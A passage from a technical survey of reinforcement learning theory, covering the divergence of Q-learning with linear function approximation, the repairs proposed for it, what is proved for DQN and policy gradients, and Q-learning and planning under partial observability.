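Leemon Baird (1995) gave the best-known example of divergence. It has seven states and two actions, and all rewards are zero. One action always leads to state 7, and the other leads to one of states 1 to 6 at random. The behaviour policy picks the first action with probability 1/7, which makes all seven states equally common.

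*Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) lists the features in Baird's example. For the first action, the estimate is w₀ + 2w_s in each state s from 1 to 6, and 2w₀ + w₇ in state 7. When w₀ is large and positive, the targets in the six outer states contain 2γw₀, where γ is the discount factor, so updates there tend to push w₀ higher still. Updates in state 7 pull it down, but they are too rare to offset this. Baird showed that the weights diverge when γ is large enough.

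The incremental updates diverge because each correction also changes other estimates. The cause isn't a shortage of weights, since the 14 weights can represent any table of values for the 14 state-action pairs. An exact fit after each Bellman step would therefore introduce no approximation error.

Both examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping (using the learner's own estimates in its targets) and off-policy data (data from a policy other than the one whose values the learner estimates). Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad". In the two-state example, removing any one of the three makes the learner converge. Using a table restores the contraction. Fitting w to observed long-run returns instead of bootstrapped targets gives w = 1 at once, and running the process without restarts also leads to w = 1.

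However, that example has no choice of actions. When the agent also improves its policy, the data distribution changes with the weights. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Melo and colleagues prove that it converges with linear features if the policy keeps exploring and changes smoothly enough as the weights change. As exploration fades, the policy approaches the greedy one, which can switch actions after a tiny change in the weights, so the theorem no longer applies.

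### No solution, or too many

With a table, the Bellman operator always has exactly one fixed point. The counterpart under function approximation is a solution of the projected Bellman equation, a set of weights that a Bellman step followed by a fit leaves unchanged. There may be no such solution, or more than one.

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show this with a single weight θ, two actions and a fixed behaviour policy. They minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and use nonnegative features. The action with the lowest estimated cost in a state then depends only on the sign of θ. The average update plotted against θ therefore forms two straight lines that meet at θ = 0, and the right-hand one always slopes down.

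If the left-hand line slopes down too, there is one solution and it is stable. If it slopes up, the graph has the shape of a tent. When the top of the tent is above zero, there are two solutions, and a weight that starts below the lower one runs off to minus infinity. When the top is below zero, there is no solution and the weight runs off from any starting point. (The height of the top is the average of cost times feature. The paper's proposition prints the signs for these two cases the wrong way round, but its formula for the average update settles the matter.)

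Melo and colleagues give a condition that rules all this out for a fixed behaviour policy. In the corrected version of their paper, the mean squares of the features under the behaviour policy must be more than 2γ² times those under every greedy policy, in every direction of weight space. They call this "quite restrictive". If the features have the same length for all actions, it requires γ < 1/√2, or about 0.71. The condition isn't necessary for convergence, since tabular Q-learning has features of equal length and so fails it at γ = 0.9, but still converges for a different reason.

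### Bounded weights

For almost thirty years after Baird's example, it was unclear whether a sensible behaviour policy could prevent unmodified linear Q-learning from diverging. Meyn (2024) proved that it can. The behaviour policy is again a softmax with a small probability ε of a random action. Once the weights are large, the softmax divides the estimates by the size of the weights, so the policy doesn't keep getting greedier as the weights grow. Under mild conditions on the features and the MDP, the weights then end up within a fixed bound wherever they start, and the projected Bellman equation has at least one solution.

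The policy has to be close to greedy so that the data come from nearly the same policy that the targets refer to. Meyn's theorem requires ε < (1 − γ)²/((1 − γ)² + γ²), which is 1.2% for γ = 0.9 and 0.01% for γ = 0.99. This condition is sufficient, but larger values can also work. In Meyn's simulations of Baird's example with a reward added in state 7, an agent that acted randomly half the time converged at γ = 0.95 and diverged at γ = 0.99, where less exploration restored convergence.

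Liu and colleagues add a rate, with a two-term bound on the mean squared size of the weights. One term is proportional to the squared size of the starting weights and shrinks to zero, almost exponentially for step sizes that decay more slowly than 1/t. The other is a constant, so the bound does not go to zero, whereas their tabular bound on the distance to Q\* does.

A bounded sequence of weights can fail to converge. Mehta and Meyn prove that with one weight it converges to one of finitely many solutions. With two weights, the available theory can't rule out an endless cycle, and with more weights the behaviour may be even more complicated.

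Even if the weights converge, the policy may be bad. Mehta and Meyn construct an MDP with two states, two actions, γ = 0.75 and two features. The first feature is Q\* itself, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right. The second is the optimal action-value function for different costs. They train with ε = 0.001 and a nearly greedy softmax, in line with the boundedness theorem, and find a second stable solution at about (0.008, 0.994). Of 500 runs from a starting point chosen between the two solutions, roughly half reached each. The policy at the wrong solution has an expected discounted cost of 6.56 from the first state, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

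The wrong solution persists because the two sets of costs agree on every state-action pair that its own greedy policy visits. The average Bellman error on those pairs is zero, so most of the agent's data do not, on average, change the weights. With a table, even rare exploration would eventually correct the other entries. Here the same two weights have to fit all the pairs, and the frequent ones dominate the fit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign, as happens here.

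If the agent acts completely at random in this MDP, the correct weights are the only solution and the algorithm converges to them from any initial weights. Baird's example needs the opposite. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains why random behaviour works here, and suggest training several times and keeping the policy that performs best.

### Repairs and what they cost

Other researchers change the algorithm to guarantee convergence. They often use a target network, a second copy of the weights that computes the targets and changes only slowly or occasionally, which keeps the targets steadier. A target network alone doesn't guarantee convergence. In the two-state example, even if the copy stays frozen until the main weight has fully adjusted, each refresh multiplies the error by 1.08.

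*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) proves that linear Q-learning with a target network and truncation is stable and approaches Q\* up to a function approximation error, with finite-sample bounds. Truncation clips the estimates in the targets to the range that true values can take, which is ±10 for rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9.

Another option is to penalise large weights. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combine a target network with ridge regularisation, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the error the learner minimises. They prove convergence for linear Q-learning even when the behaviour policy changes during training. The limit solves the penalised problem, which may be far from the original one.

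The designer can also choose a fitting step that never increases the largest error, such as averaging. If a group of states shares one value, the fit replaces their targets with an average, and an average of errors can't exceed the largest of them, so the Bellman step followed by the fit is still a contraction.

*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) extends this idea to continuous states and actions. A "compression" map averages the Bellman targets into a possibly infinite set of coefficients, and a "reconstruction" map turns the coefficients back into action values. Neither map can increase the largest error, so the combined operator has a unique fixed point. Wang proves that two algorithms converge to this point using a single run of data from a fixed behaviour policy. After n steps, their error shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors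 and a factor for the complexity of the representation. The method can also train the output layer of a neural network whose other layers are frozen.

Wang states that this fixed point is generally different from Q\*. If compressing and reconstructing Q\* changes each entry by at most e, then by the contraction argument the final estimates are off by at most e/(1 − γ), or 100e for γ = 0.99.

The price of each repair shows up in the two-state example. The following results assume exact fits, equal weighting of the states and a start from zero:

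| Method | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 2 |
| No repair, or a target network alone | Diverges | Diverges |
| Target network with truncation at ±10 | −5.48 | −10 |
| Target network with ridge penalty w² | −0.67 | −1.33 |
| One shared value for both states | −3 | −3 |

All three repairs converge but get the sign of both values wrong. In the first two cases, some choice of the weight would have represented the true values exactly. The example is deliberately awkward, and these methods can do much better on other problems, but convergence alone doesn't guarantee that the limit is a good approximation.

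Some problems avoid the trade-off. In a linear MDP, the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, so a Bellman step always produces a function that is linear in those features, and fitting it adds no approximation error. Meyn describes the theory for this case as relatively complete, but it is difficult to find features for which the assumption holds.

Gradient descent on the squared Bellman error minimises a definite objective, but Mehta and Meyn show that this objective has two local minima in their two-state MDP under nearly greedy training, and the algorithm can end up at either.

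### What is proved for deep Q-networks

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced for Atari games, replaces the linear formula with a neural network. It uses a target network and a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that it samples at random for its updates. Both often help in practice. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the tabular theorem doesn't cover DQN. The linear results above don't cover it either, because the network's features change during training.

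Some theorems cover idealised versions of DQN. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied ridge penalties). They show that the largest error in the estimates shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the replay buffer size, under conditions that include the network being able to represent the true action values exactly. The survey later calls DQN "convergent" without qualification, which is more than the theorem supports.

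Exact representation can't be sufficient by itself, since the two-state example and Mehta and Meyn's MDP both satisfy it. The other assumptions matter too. Liu and colleagues compare four analyses of Q-learning with neural networks. Three assume a fixed behaviour policy, and two of those also assume that this policy is already close to optimal in a strong sense.

Nobody has proved that DQN, as used in practice, converges on general problems, or that its limit would be close to optimal. Nobody has proved that it must fail, either. The counterexamples show that no convergence theorem can cover Q-learning with every approximator and every source of data, but they don't settle what happens with a particular network on a particular task. Chen and Maguluri also regard the theory of Q-learning with function approximation, including DQN, as incomplete.

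### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem of fitting Bellman targets by parameterizing the policy itself and adjusting its parameters in the direction that increases the expected return. In the tabular softmax version, each state-action pair has a parameter θ(s, a), and the agent picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)).

For finite MDPs, researchers have proved that gradient ascent on these parameters converges to a globally optimal policy, given exact gradients, a suitable step size and a starting distribution that covers every state. This isn't obvious, because the expected return can have flat regions as a function of the parameters.

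It can be extremely slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct MDPs where the number of steps is at least of the order

(1/η) |S|^(2^(Ω(1/(1−γ))))

where η is the step size and |S| the number of states. The Ω means that the inner exponent grows at least in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). This holds even with exact gradients, a benign initial policy and starting states that make exploration easy, so neither noise nor poor exploration is to blame.

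A single state with two actions shows part of the reason. Let the rewards be 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the better action. The gradient for each parameter has size p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is small. With η = 1, raising p from 0.1% to 50% takes about 500 steps, and reaching 90% takes only 7 more. In a long chain of states, the delays can compound. While the agent still acts badly in later states, a gradient step may raise the probability of the wrong action in an earlier state, making the right one even rarer.

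When a general neural network represents the policy, the usual guarantee is weaker. Given unbiased gradient estimates, a smooth enough objective and suitable step sizes, standard results on stochastic gradient methods show that the gradient approaches zero, at least along some of the iterates. A stationary point, where the gradient is zero, may be the best policy, a local optimum or a saddle point. A very bad policy can satisfy a guarantee that the gradient is close to zero. In the one-state example at p = 0.1%, each component of the gradient is only about 0.001 in size, although the agent picks the worse action 999 times out of 1,000.

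Many practical methods are actor-critic methods, which use a learned value function (the critic) to reduce the variance of the gradient estimates for the policy (the actor). Mehta and Meyn consider the theory of these methods far stronger than that of Q-learning. But they add that the versions popular today reduce variance in ways that bias the gradient estimates, so the classical guarantees for unbiased gradient ascent don't apply.

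## What Q-learning converges to when the state is hidden

An agent that can't observe the true state can still run Q-learning by indexing the Q-table with an agent state z. After each step, a fixed rule φ computes the new agent state from the old one, the new observation and the last action, so that z′ = φ(z, o′, a). The Q-learning update stays the same, with z in place of s.

The convergence proof fails at the step showing that the noise has mean zero at every update, because the expected target now depends on history that the table doesn't record. The fitting problems of function approximation don't arise, since each observation-action pair still has its own entry.

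If the behaviour policy is fixed, Q-learning often still converges, but to the solution of a different problem from the one the designer intended to solve.

### The artificial MDP

Suppose that the behaviour policy μ picks actions from the agent state alone. The hidden state and the agent state together then form a Markov chain, even though the agent state by itself doesn't. If this chain settles down, there is a well-defined long-run frequency ζ_μ(s | z), the fraction of visits to agent state z during which the hidden state is s. These frequencies define an average reward and an average transition probability for each agent state and action:

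r_μ(z, a) = Σ_s ζ_μ(s | z) r(s, a)

P_μ(z′ | z, a) = Σ_s ζ_μ(s | z) Pr(z′ | s, z, a)

The last factor is the total probability of the observations for which φ outputs z′. r_μ and P_μ define an MDP whose states are the agent states. This MDP is artificial because it treats the hidden state at each visit to z as drawn from ζ_μ independently of the past.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove that the table converges almost surely to the optimal action values of this MDP. They make two assumptions:

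- The step sizes for each pair (z, a) have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares.
- Under μ, the joint process of hidden state, observation, agent state and action converges to a limiting distribution that gives every pair (z, a) positive probability.

Strictly, the 2025 theorem concerns a regularised update that replaces the maximum with a smoother function. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), by the same authors, proves the version with an ordinary maximum as a special case of another theorem.

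The proof splits the error in the table into three parts. The first comes from the gap between each sampled reward and r_μ, and the second from the gap between the value of the sampled next agent state and its average under P_μ. Neither gap has mean zero at every step, but both average to zero over a long run, so updating with shrinking step sizes averages them out. The third part comes from the errors still in the table, and the discount factor shrinks it as in the fully observed case.

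Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, show that Q-learning with step sizes based on visit counts converges if, for each agent state-action pair, the running average of the costs and the frequencies of the next agent states converge. The environment doesn't have to be a POMDP, and it may contain other agents. This requirement is still stronger than in an MDP, where the behaviour policy can keep changing as long as it tries every pair infinitely often. When the state is hidden, the long-run frequencies must also converge, because the limit is defined in terms of them.

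### Two states that look the same

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, had already proved in 1994 that Q-learning converges in this sense when the agent state is the latest observation. They also gave a two-state POMDP that shows how bad the limit can be:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | +1, move to state 2 | −1, stay |
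| **State 2** | −1, stay | +1, move to state 1 |

Both states produce the same observation. If the agent state is just that observation, the table has only two entries, one for action A and one for action B. With γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the state would earn a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 10.

Suppose the behaviour policy plays A 80% of the time. Playing A always leads to state 2 and playing B to state 1, so the agent spends 80% of its time in state 2. The average reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 for A and +0.6 for B. Since there is only one agent state, the artificial MDP always returns to it. The learned value of B is therefore 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and that of A is −0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.8.

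The greedy policy always plays B. From state 1 this earns −1 at every step, a value of −10. From state 2 it earns +1 once and then −1 at every later step, a value of −8. The estimate of 6 is wrong because B earns +1 only when the agent has just played A, which never happens if the agent always plays B. The average reward in the data comes from the old policy, but the maximum in the target is taken as if that average would stay the same under the new one.

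Other behaviour policies give different limits. The last column is the real value of the greedy policy when each starting state is equally likely:

| Share of A in the behaviour policy | Learned value of A | Learned value of B | Greedy policy | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.84 | 9.8 | Always B | −9 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 6 | Always B | −9 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2 | Always B | −9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Tie | 0 if each tie is broken at random |
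| 20% | 6 | 4.8 | Always A | −9 |

In an MDP, the limit doesn't depend on the behaviour policy, so Q-learning can learn from exploratory data. Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm for POMDPs can keep this advantage in general. In this example, the highest learned values also come from the most lopsided data, so a designer who compared training runs by their learned values would pick the least accurate one.

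Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 multiplies the loss by 1,000. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce performance by an arbitrarily large amount, and that performance can't be relied on to decline gradually as the state becomes harder to observe. Their example is extreme, however, since the two states require opposite actions. They also mention evidence that treating observations as states can work well on particular problems.

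### When the behaviour policy follows the table

Agents usually explore with a policy that depends on the current table. Suppose the agent plays the action with the higher entry 80% of the time and the other action 20% of the time. If A's entry stayed higher from some point on, the behaviour policy would be fixed, and by the convergence theorem the entries would approach 4.8 for A and 6 for B, which would make B's entry higher. By the same argument, B's entry cannot stay higher either. The greedy action therefore keeps switching, although the two entries may still approach each other as the step sizes shrink.

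Perkins (2001), in *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, constructs POMDPs in which this happens to Q-learning and to a version of SARSA. In these problems, no policy is greedy with respect to the values that the algorithm learns while following it, so the algorithm can't converge to any policy. (The symmetric example above has one way out, which is an exact tie broken at random.)

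The problem arises because behaviour changes abruptly when one entry overtakes the other. Perkins and Pendrith (2002), in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, proved that both algorithms always have at least one fixed point if the action probabilities vary continuously with the table, as they do under softmax exploration. A table determines a policy, and the policy determines the table that Q-learning would converge to. If both steps are continuous and the values stay in a bounded range, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some table maps to itself.

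A fixed point need not attract the learner. In the two-state example, if the behaviour policy plays A with probability p, the learned value of A minus that of B is 2 − 4p. Let the agent choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β makes it greedier. The only fixed point is p = 1/2, for every β. Now suppose that the agent trains to convergence under one policy, switches to the softmax of the new table, and repeats. Starting from p = 60%, this gives:

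| Round | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 45% | 12% |
| 2 | 52% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 49% | Below 0.01% |

For β = 0.5 the policy settles at choosing A 50% of the time, but for β = 5 it eventually swings between almost always choosing A and almost always choosing B. Updating the policy after every small change to the table avoids the overshoot here, because near the tie the updates move the values back towards the tie on average, for any β. Perkins and Pendrith's theorem proves that a fixed point exists, but not that incremental learning converges to it in other POMDPs.

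### Random policies and memory

At p = 1/2 the agent earns 0 on average, compared with −9. From an even start, playing A with a constant probability p earns an average of −9(2p − 1)², so 50% is the best that an agent with no memory and no clock can do. An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. When the state is hidden, the best policy that uses only the current observation may have to be random, in which case an algorithm that picks a greedy action can't find it. Singh and colleagues compare this to zero-sum games, where a player randomises because the opponent's choice is hidden.

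They therefore proposed searching over stochastic memoryless policies, which give a probability for each action after each observation. It is less clear what such a search should maximise, because the policy that is best from every state in an MDP may have no equivalent that is best from every observation when states are hidden. Suppose that two different observations lead to two states that look the same. The first action gives a reward of +100 in one state and −100 in the other, and the second action does the reverse. Making the first action more likely then raises the value of one starting observation and lowers the value of the other.

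Singh and colleagues recommend using the average reward per step, which gives one number for each policy. In a follow-up, the same three researchers proposed an algorithm that improves a stochastic policy on this criterion and converges to a local optimum. Williams and Singh later tested this kind of learning in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*.

In the two-state example, an agent does much better if it remembers its last action. Action A always leads to state 2 and B always leads to state 1, so using the last action as the agent state is enough to identify the hidden state. The learned values are 10 for switching actions and 8 for repeating the last one, under any behaviour policy that keeps trying both. An agent that doesn't know its starting state has to guess its first action, so its return from the start is either 8 or 10.

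But more memory doesn't always lead to a better result. Perkins tested this with his own algorithm, which replaces Q-learning's one-step targets with the total reward of whole episodes. It defines the value of an action in an agent state as the reward the agent would get if it took that action every time it met that agent state, not just once. Under this definition, a deterministic policy is greedy for its own values exactly when it is locally optimal, meaning that changing the action in any one agent state wouldn't improve it. Perkins proved that if the algorithm settles on a policy, that policy is locally optimal with probability 1. He conjectured that the algorithm always settles but didn't prove it.

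His test problem was a small grid with a goal worth +1, a trap worth −1 and a cost of 0.04 for each other move. The agent could see only whether the squares to its left and right were open. He ran the algorithm 100 times with each kind of agent state:

| Agent state | Value of the policies found | Episodes before the runs settled |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.243 in all runs | Under 5,000 |
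| Current and previous observation | 0.622 in 75 runs, 0.304 in 25 | Up to 3.6 million |
| Current observation and a two-state memory that the agent controls | Between 0.119 and 0.622 for the runs at a local optimum | Some unsettled after 10 million |

Memory more than doubled the best value, but it also added many policies to search and many places where the search could get stuck. Some runs with the two-state memory did worse than every run without memory.

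In the two-state aliasing example, always playing A and always playing B are both locally optimal, and each has a value of −9 when the two starting states are equally likely. An algorithm that converges reliably can still converge to a bad policy if it searches only deterministic policies and the agent state is too coarse.

### How much history is enough

A common agent state is a window of the last N actions and the N + 1 observations around them. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, proved that Q-learning on such windows converges when the hidden state has suitably stable long-run behaviour under the exploring policy. They also showed that the resulting policy is nearly optimal under filter stability, which means that the belief about the hidden state eventually stops depending on its starting value.

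In the two-room example from the first section, where a sensor identifies the object's room 85% of the time, suppose that one observer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the object is on the left, and another with 0.1. Both then see the same run of "left" readings:

| Readings of "left" | First observer | Second observer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.386 | 0.464 |
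| 3 | 0.995 | 0.953 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.9985 | 0.001 |

After five readings, the starting belief hardly matters, and neither would anything that happened before the window. A window is enough to act well if it gives almost the same belief regardless of what came before it, as it does here.

Kara and Yüksel measure this with a quantity L_t, which compares two beliefs after both are updated on the same window of N steps. At time t, one starts as the true belief given everything so far, and the other starts as the long-run distribution of the hidden state under the exploring policy. L_t is the expected total variation distance between the updated beliefs, under the policy that makes it largest. The distance is scaled to run from 0 for identical beliefs to 2 for beliefs that share no state. L_t averages over observations because a single surprising reading can push beliefs apart. In the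 two-room example, one reading of "left" turns beliefs of 0.01 and 0.1 into 0.05 and 0.39.

If c_max is the largest possible size of a one-step cost, the expected loss from using the learned policy instead of the optimal one is at most

(2c_max/(1 − γ)) Σ_t γ^t L_t

where the comparison starts once the first window is full. If no L_t exceeds L, this is at most 2c_max L/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, the bound is 200L. No policy can lose more than 10 in this case, so the bound has content only when L is below 0.05.

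In the two-state aliasing example, a window with one past action determines the hidden state, so L_t = 0 and the learned policy is optimal. With no past actions and the 80% behaviour policy, L_t can reach 1.6. The bound is then around 300, although two policies can't differ in value by more than 20.

Beliefs forget their starting point for two main reasons. One is that the hidden state itself mixes. Suppose that the object changes rooms with probability 0.3 at every step, whatever the agent does. Even with a useless sensor, each step multiplies the difference between two beliefs by 0.4. The long-run distribution is half and half, so L_t is at most 0.4^N, and the bound on the loss for γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 becomes 200 × 0.4^N:

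| Window length N | Bound on the expected loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.13 |

Kara and Yüksel prove exponential decay of this kind for more general problems, under explicit conditions on the transitions and observations.

The other reason is that observations reveal the state, as with the repeated readings above. According to Kara and Yüksel, arguments of this type often show only that the influence of the starting belief eventually vanishes, not how fast, so a designer can't use them to choose the window length.

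If neither reason applies, a longer window may not help. Suppose a robot passes a sign that shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. If the corridor is longer than the window, the agent state no longer includes the sign when the robot reaches the turn. Lengthening the window makes no difference until it covers the entire corridor. An agent state that stored only the direction on the sign would solve the problem with one bit, but the designer would have to know that the sign matters or find a way for the agent to learn this.

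Longer windows also need bigger tables. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, the table has 40^(N+1) entries, which is 1,600 for N = 1 and about 2.6 million for N = 3. All of them need repeated visits. (How much data and computation hidden state requires in general is the subject of the next section.)

A small window can help even when it doesn't restore the Markov property. In Kara and Yüksel's 2024 example, an operator decides whether to repair a machine. A hidden disturbance breaks the machine and makes repairs fail, and it has a 60% chance of persisting from one step to the next. If the agent state is only the machine's current condition, Q-learning learns to repair the machine whenever it is broken, at a discounted cost of about 1.66. If the agent state also includes the previous condition, Q-learning learns to repair only after two broken steps in a row, and the cost falls to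 about 1.59. A repair attempted as soon as the machine breaks fails 60% of the time, compared with 40% after waiting one step.

The same theory covers a continuous state that the designer has divided into cells. The table records only the cell, so the position inside it is hidden. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1, and moving it by some distance changes both the one-step cost and the distribution of the next state by at most that distance. With γ = 0.9, Kara and Yüksel's bound on the loss is 2,000 times the width of the widest cell. The loss can't exceed 10 here, so the bound is useful only with more than 200 equal cells. Unlike in the divergent examples with function approximation, Q-learning on such cells converges if the process under the exploring policy has stable long-run averages and visits every cell with every action.

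### Periodic and regularised Q-learning

Alternating between A and B is also optimal in the two-state aliasing example, apart from a possible wrong guess at the start. It requires a clock but no record of observations or actions. A policy that changes with time can outperform the best fixed policy when the agent state is coarse, which is impossible in an MDP.

Periodic Q-learning makes use of this by keeping L tables and cycling through them. At a time t that leaves remainder ℓ when divided by L, it updates table ℓ, using the next table in its target:

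Q^ℓ(z, a) ← Q^ℓ(z, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q^(ℓ+1)(z′, a′) − Q^ℓ(z, a) ]

The algorithm uses its L tables in turn, then returns to the first. Sinha and colleagues prove that the tables converge almost surely if the behaviour policy also has period L, the usual step-size conditions hold, and the frequencies of hidden states settle into a repeating cycle in which every agent state and action occurs in every phase. The limiting tables solve an artificial MDP whose rewards and transitions also repeat with period L.

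Whether this helps depends on the behaviour policy. Suppose the agent in the two-state example uses two tables and plays A 80% of the time at even steps and 20% at odd steps. At even steps it is usually in state 1, where A is right, and at odd steps it is usually in state 2, where B is right. The greedy policy alternates between A and B, which is optimal apart from the initial guess, although the learned values are 6 instead of 10. If the agent instead plays A 80% of the time at every step, both tables converge to the same limit as before, and the greedy policy again always plays B.

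A longer period isn't always better either. Sinha and colleagues consider a line of cells in which the right action earns +1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent can't tell all the cells apart. They searched all deterministic policies of each period for the best one, with γ = 0.9 and an optimum of 10:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
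|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

Any policy with period 3 also repeats every 6 or 9 steps, so increasing the period from 3 to 6 or 9 can't lower the best value. A policy with period 3 need not repeat every 4 steps, and here the best value does fall when the period increases from 3 to 4. These figures show the best that periodic policies could achieve, and Q-learning might not find those policies.

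Regularised Q-learning produces stochastic policies instead. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, and this replaces the maximum in the target with a smooth function. For the common entropy bonus, the function is (1/β) ln Σ_a′ exp(βQ(z′, a′)), and the final policy is a softmax of the table. A smaller β means a larger bonus. The 2025 theorem of Sinha and colleagues covers this algorithm, whose limit is the solution of the artificial MDP with the same bonus added.

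In the two-state example with the 80% behaviour policy and β = 1, the final policy plays B 77% of the time instead of always. From an even start it earns −2.6, compared with −9 for the greedy policy (both figures exclude the bonus). Regularisation helps here because the best memoryless policy happens to be fully random, but the learner still favours B for the same mistaken reason as before. If the agent state includes the last action, the same bonus reduces the agent's earnings from 10 to 7.6, because the agent makes the right choice only 88% of the time.

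Sinha and colleagues checked their theorem on a POMDP with four states and two observations. In 25 runs of 100,000 steps, the Q-table approached the predicted limits. They stress that neither the regularised nor the periodic version is guaranteed to find the best policy for its agent state, and that the outcome depends largely on the exploration policy and the POMDP. With a known model, a designer can compute the limit from the formulas above and check the resulting policy before training. Without a model, the learned values alone can't show whether the policy is poor, so the designer has to run the final policy and measure its return.

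## How hard learning under partial observation is, and when it becomes tractable

Q-learning with a coarse agent state can converge to a bad policy. A more sophisticated algorithm could choose what to remember and how to explore, but it still faces three obstacles: storing the belief, computing a good policy when the model is known, and learning the model from data. A problem can have one of these obstacles without the others, and most positive results remove only some of them.

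### Storing the belief

An agent with a model can store either its history or the belief that the history implies. With two actions and two observations, there are 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible histories after 30 steps. If there are only two hidden states, the belief is a single number, and rounding it to the nearest 0.1 leaves 11 cases. But the number of rounded beliefs grows quickly with the number of hidden states:

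| Hidden states | Beliefs in multiples of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 20 | 20 million |
| 50 | 63 billion |

The standard names for these two problems are the "curse of history" and the "curse of dimensionality" (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). A planner that avoids one by brute force runs into the other.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) prove in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that for some POMDPs, even writing down a near-optimal policy takes more than quasi-polynomial space, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Quasi-polynomial means growth like n^(log n), faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than exponential. For n = 1,000, n³ is 10⁹, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

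A learner without a model can't compute the belief state. Garrido-Merchán warns that a reduction that works for planning may be useless for learning, and considers this the most common source of confusion in the area.

### Computing a policy when the model is known

In an MDP with at most K states, K actions and K time steps, dynamic programming finds an optimal policy in about K⁴ operations, or 10⁸ for K = 100. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, and hardly anyone expects a polynomial-time method for them. According to Dobson and colleagues, the problem remains this hard when the transition probabilities stay the same over time and each hidden state always produces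 the same observation.

With bounded rewards, the 1987 result rules out only exponentially small errors, so it left open whether larger errors could be achieved efficiently. Later researchers showed that getting within a constant error of the optimal value is also PSPACE-hard. Even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, as Golowich and colleagues note.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that planning with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a given value. The difficulty arises when the best achievable value exactly equals that value, because no finite precision can then settle the question. A planner that accepts a small error can ignore distant rewards and solve a finite problem instead, which is computable but may take an extremely long time.

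### The combination lock

Learning can be hard even when planning is trivial. An example is a lock with a code of H binary digits, where the agent enters one digit per step. The hidden state starts as "good", and the first wrong digit turns it "bad" for the rest of the attempt. The display is blank throughout, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if the state is still good.

A failed attempt rules out exactly one code, so no algorithm can do better than trying the codes one by one:

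| | H = 10 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible codes | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Average attempts, never repeating a code | 512.5 | About 537 million |
| Average time at one attempt per second | 9 minutes | 17 years |
| Most attempts needed if the state were visible | 11 | 31 |

The last row is much smaller because seeing the state turn bad reveals which digit was wrong, so the agent can correct it and move on to the next.

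Once the agent knows the code, it has nothing left to plan, and it can infer the hidden state from its own actions. Using the full history of actions as the agent state restores the Markov property, so Q-learning would converge to the optimal values. But for H = 30 its table would have about 2.1 billion entries, and the agent would receive no reward until it happened to enter the right code.

In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) describe the general version of this lock, which comes from earlier work. Even with only two hidden states, and with A actions per step, any algorithm that finds a good policy at least half the time needs a number of attempts exponential in the length of the code.

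### Weakly revealing POMDPs

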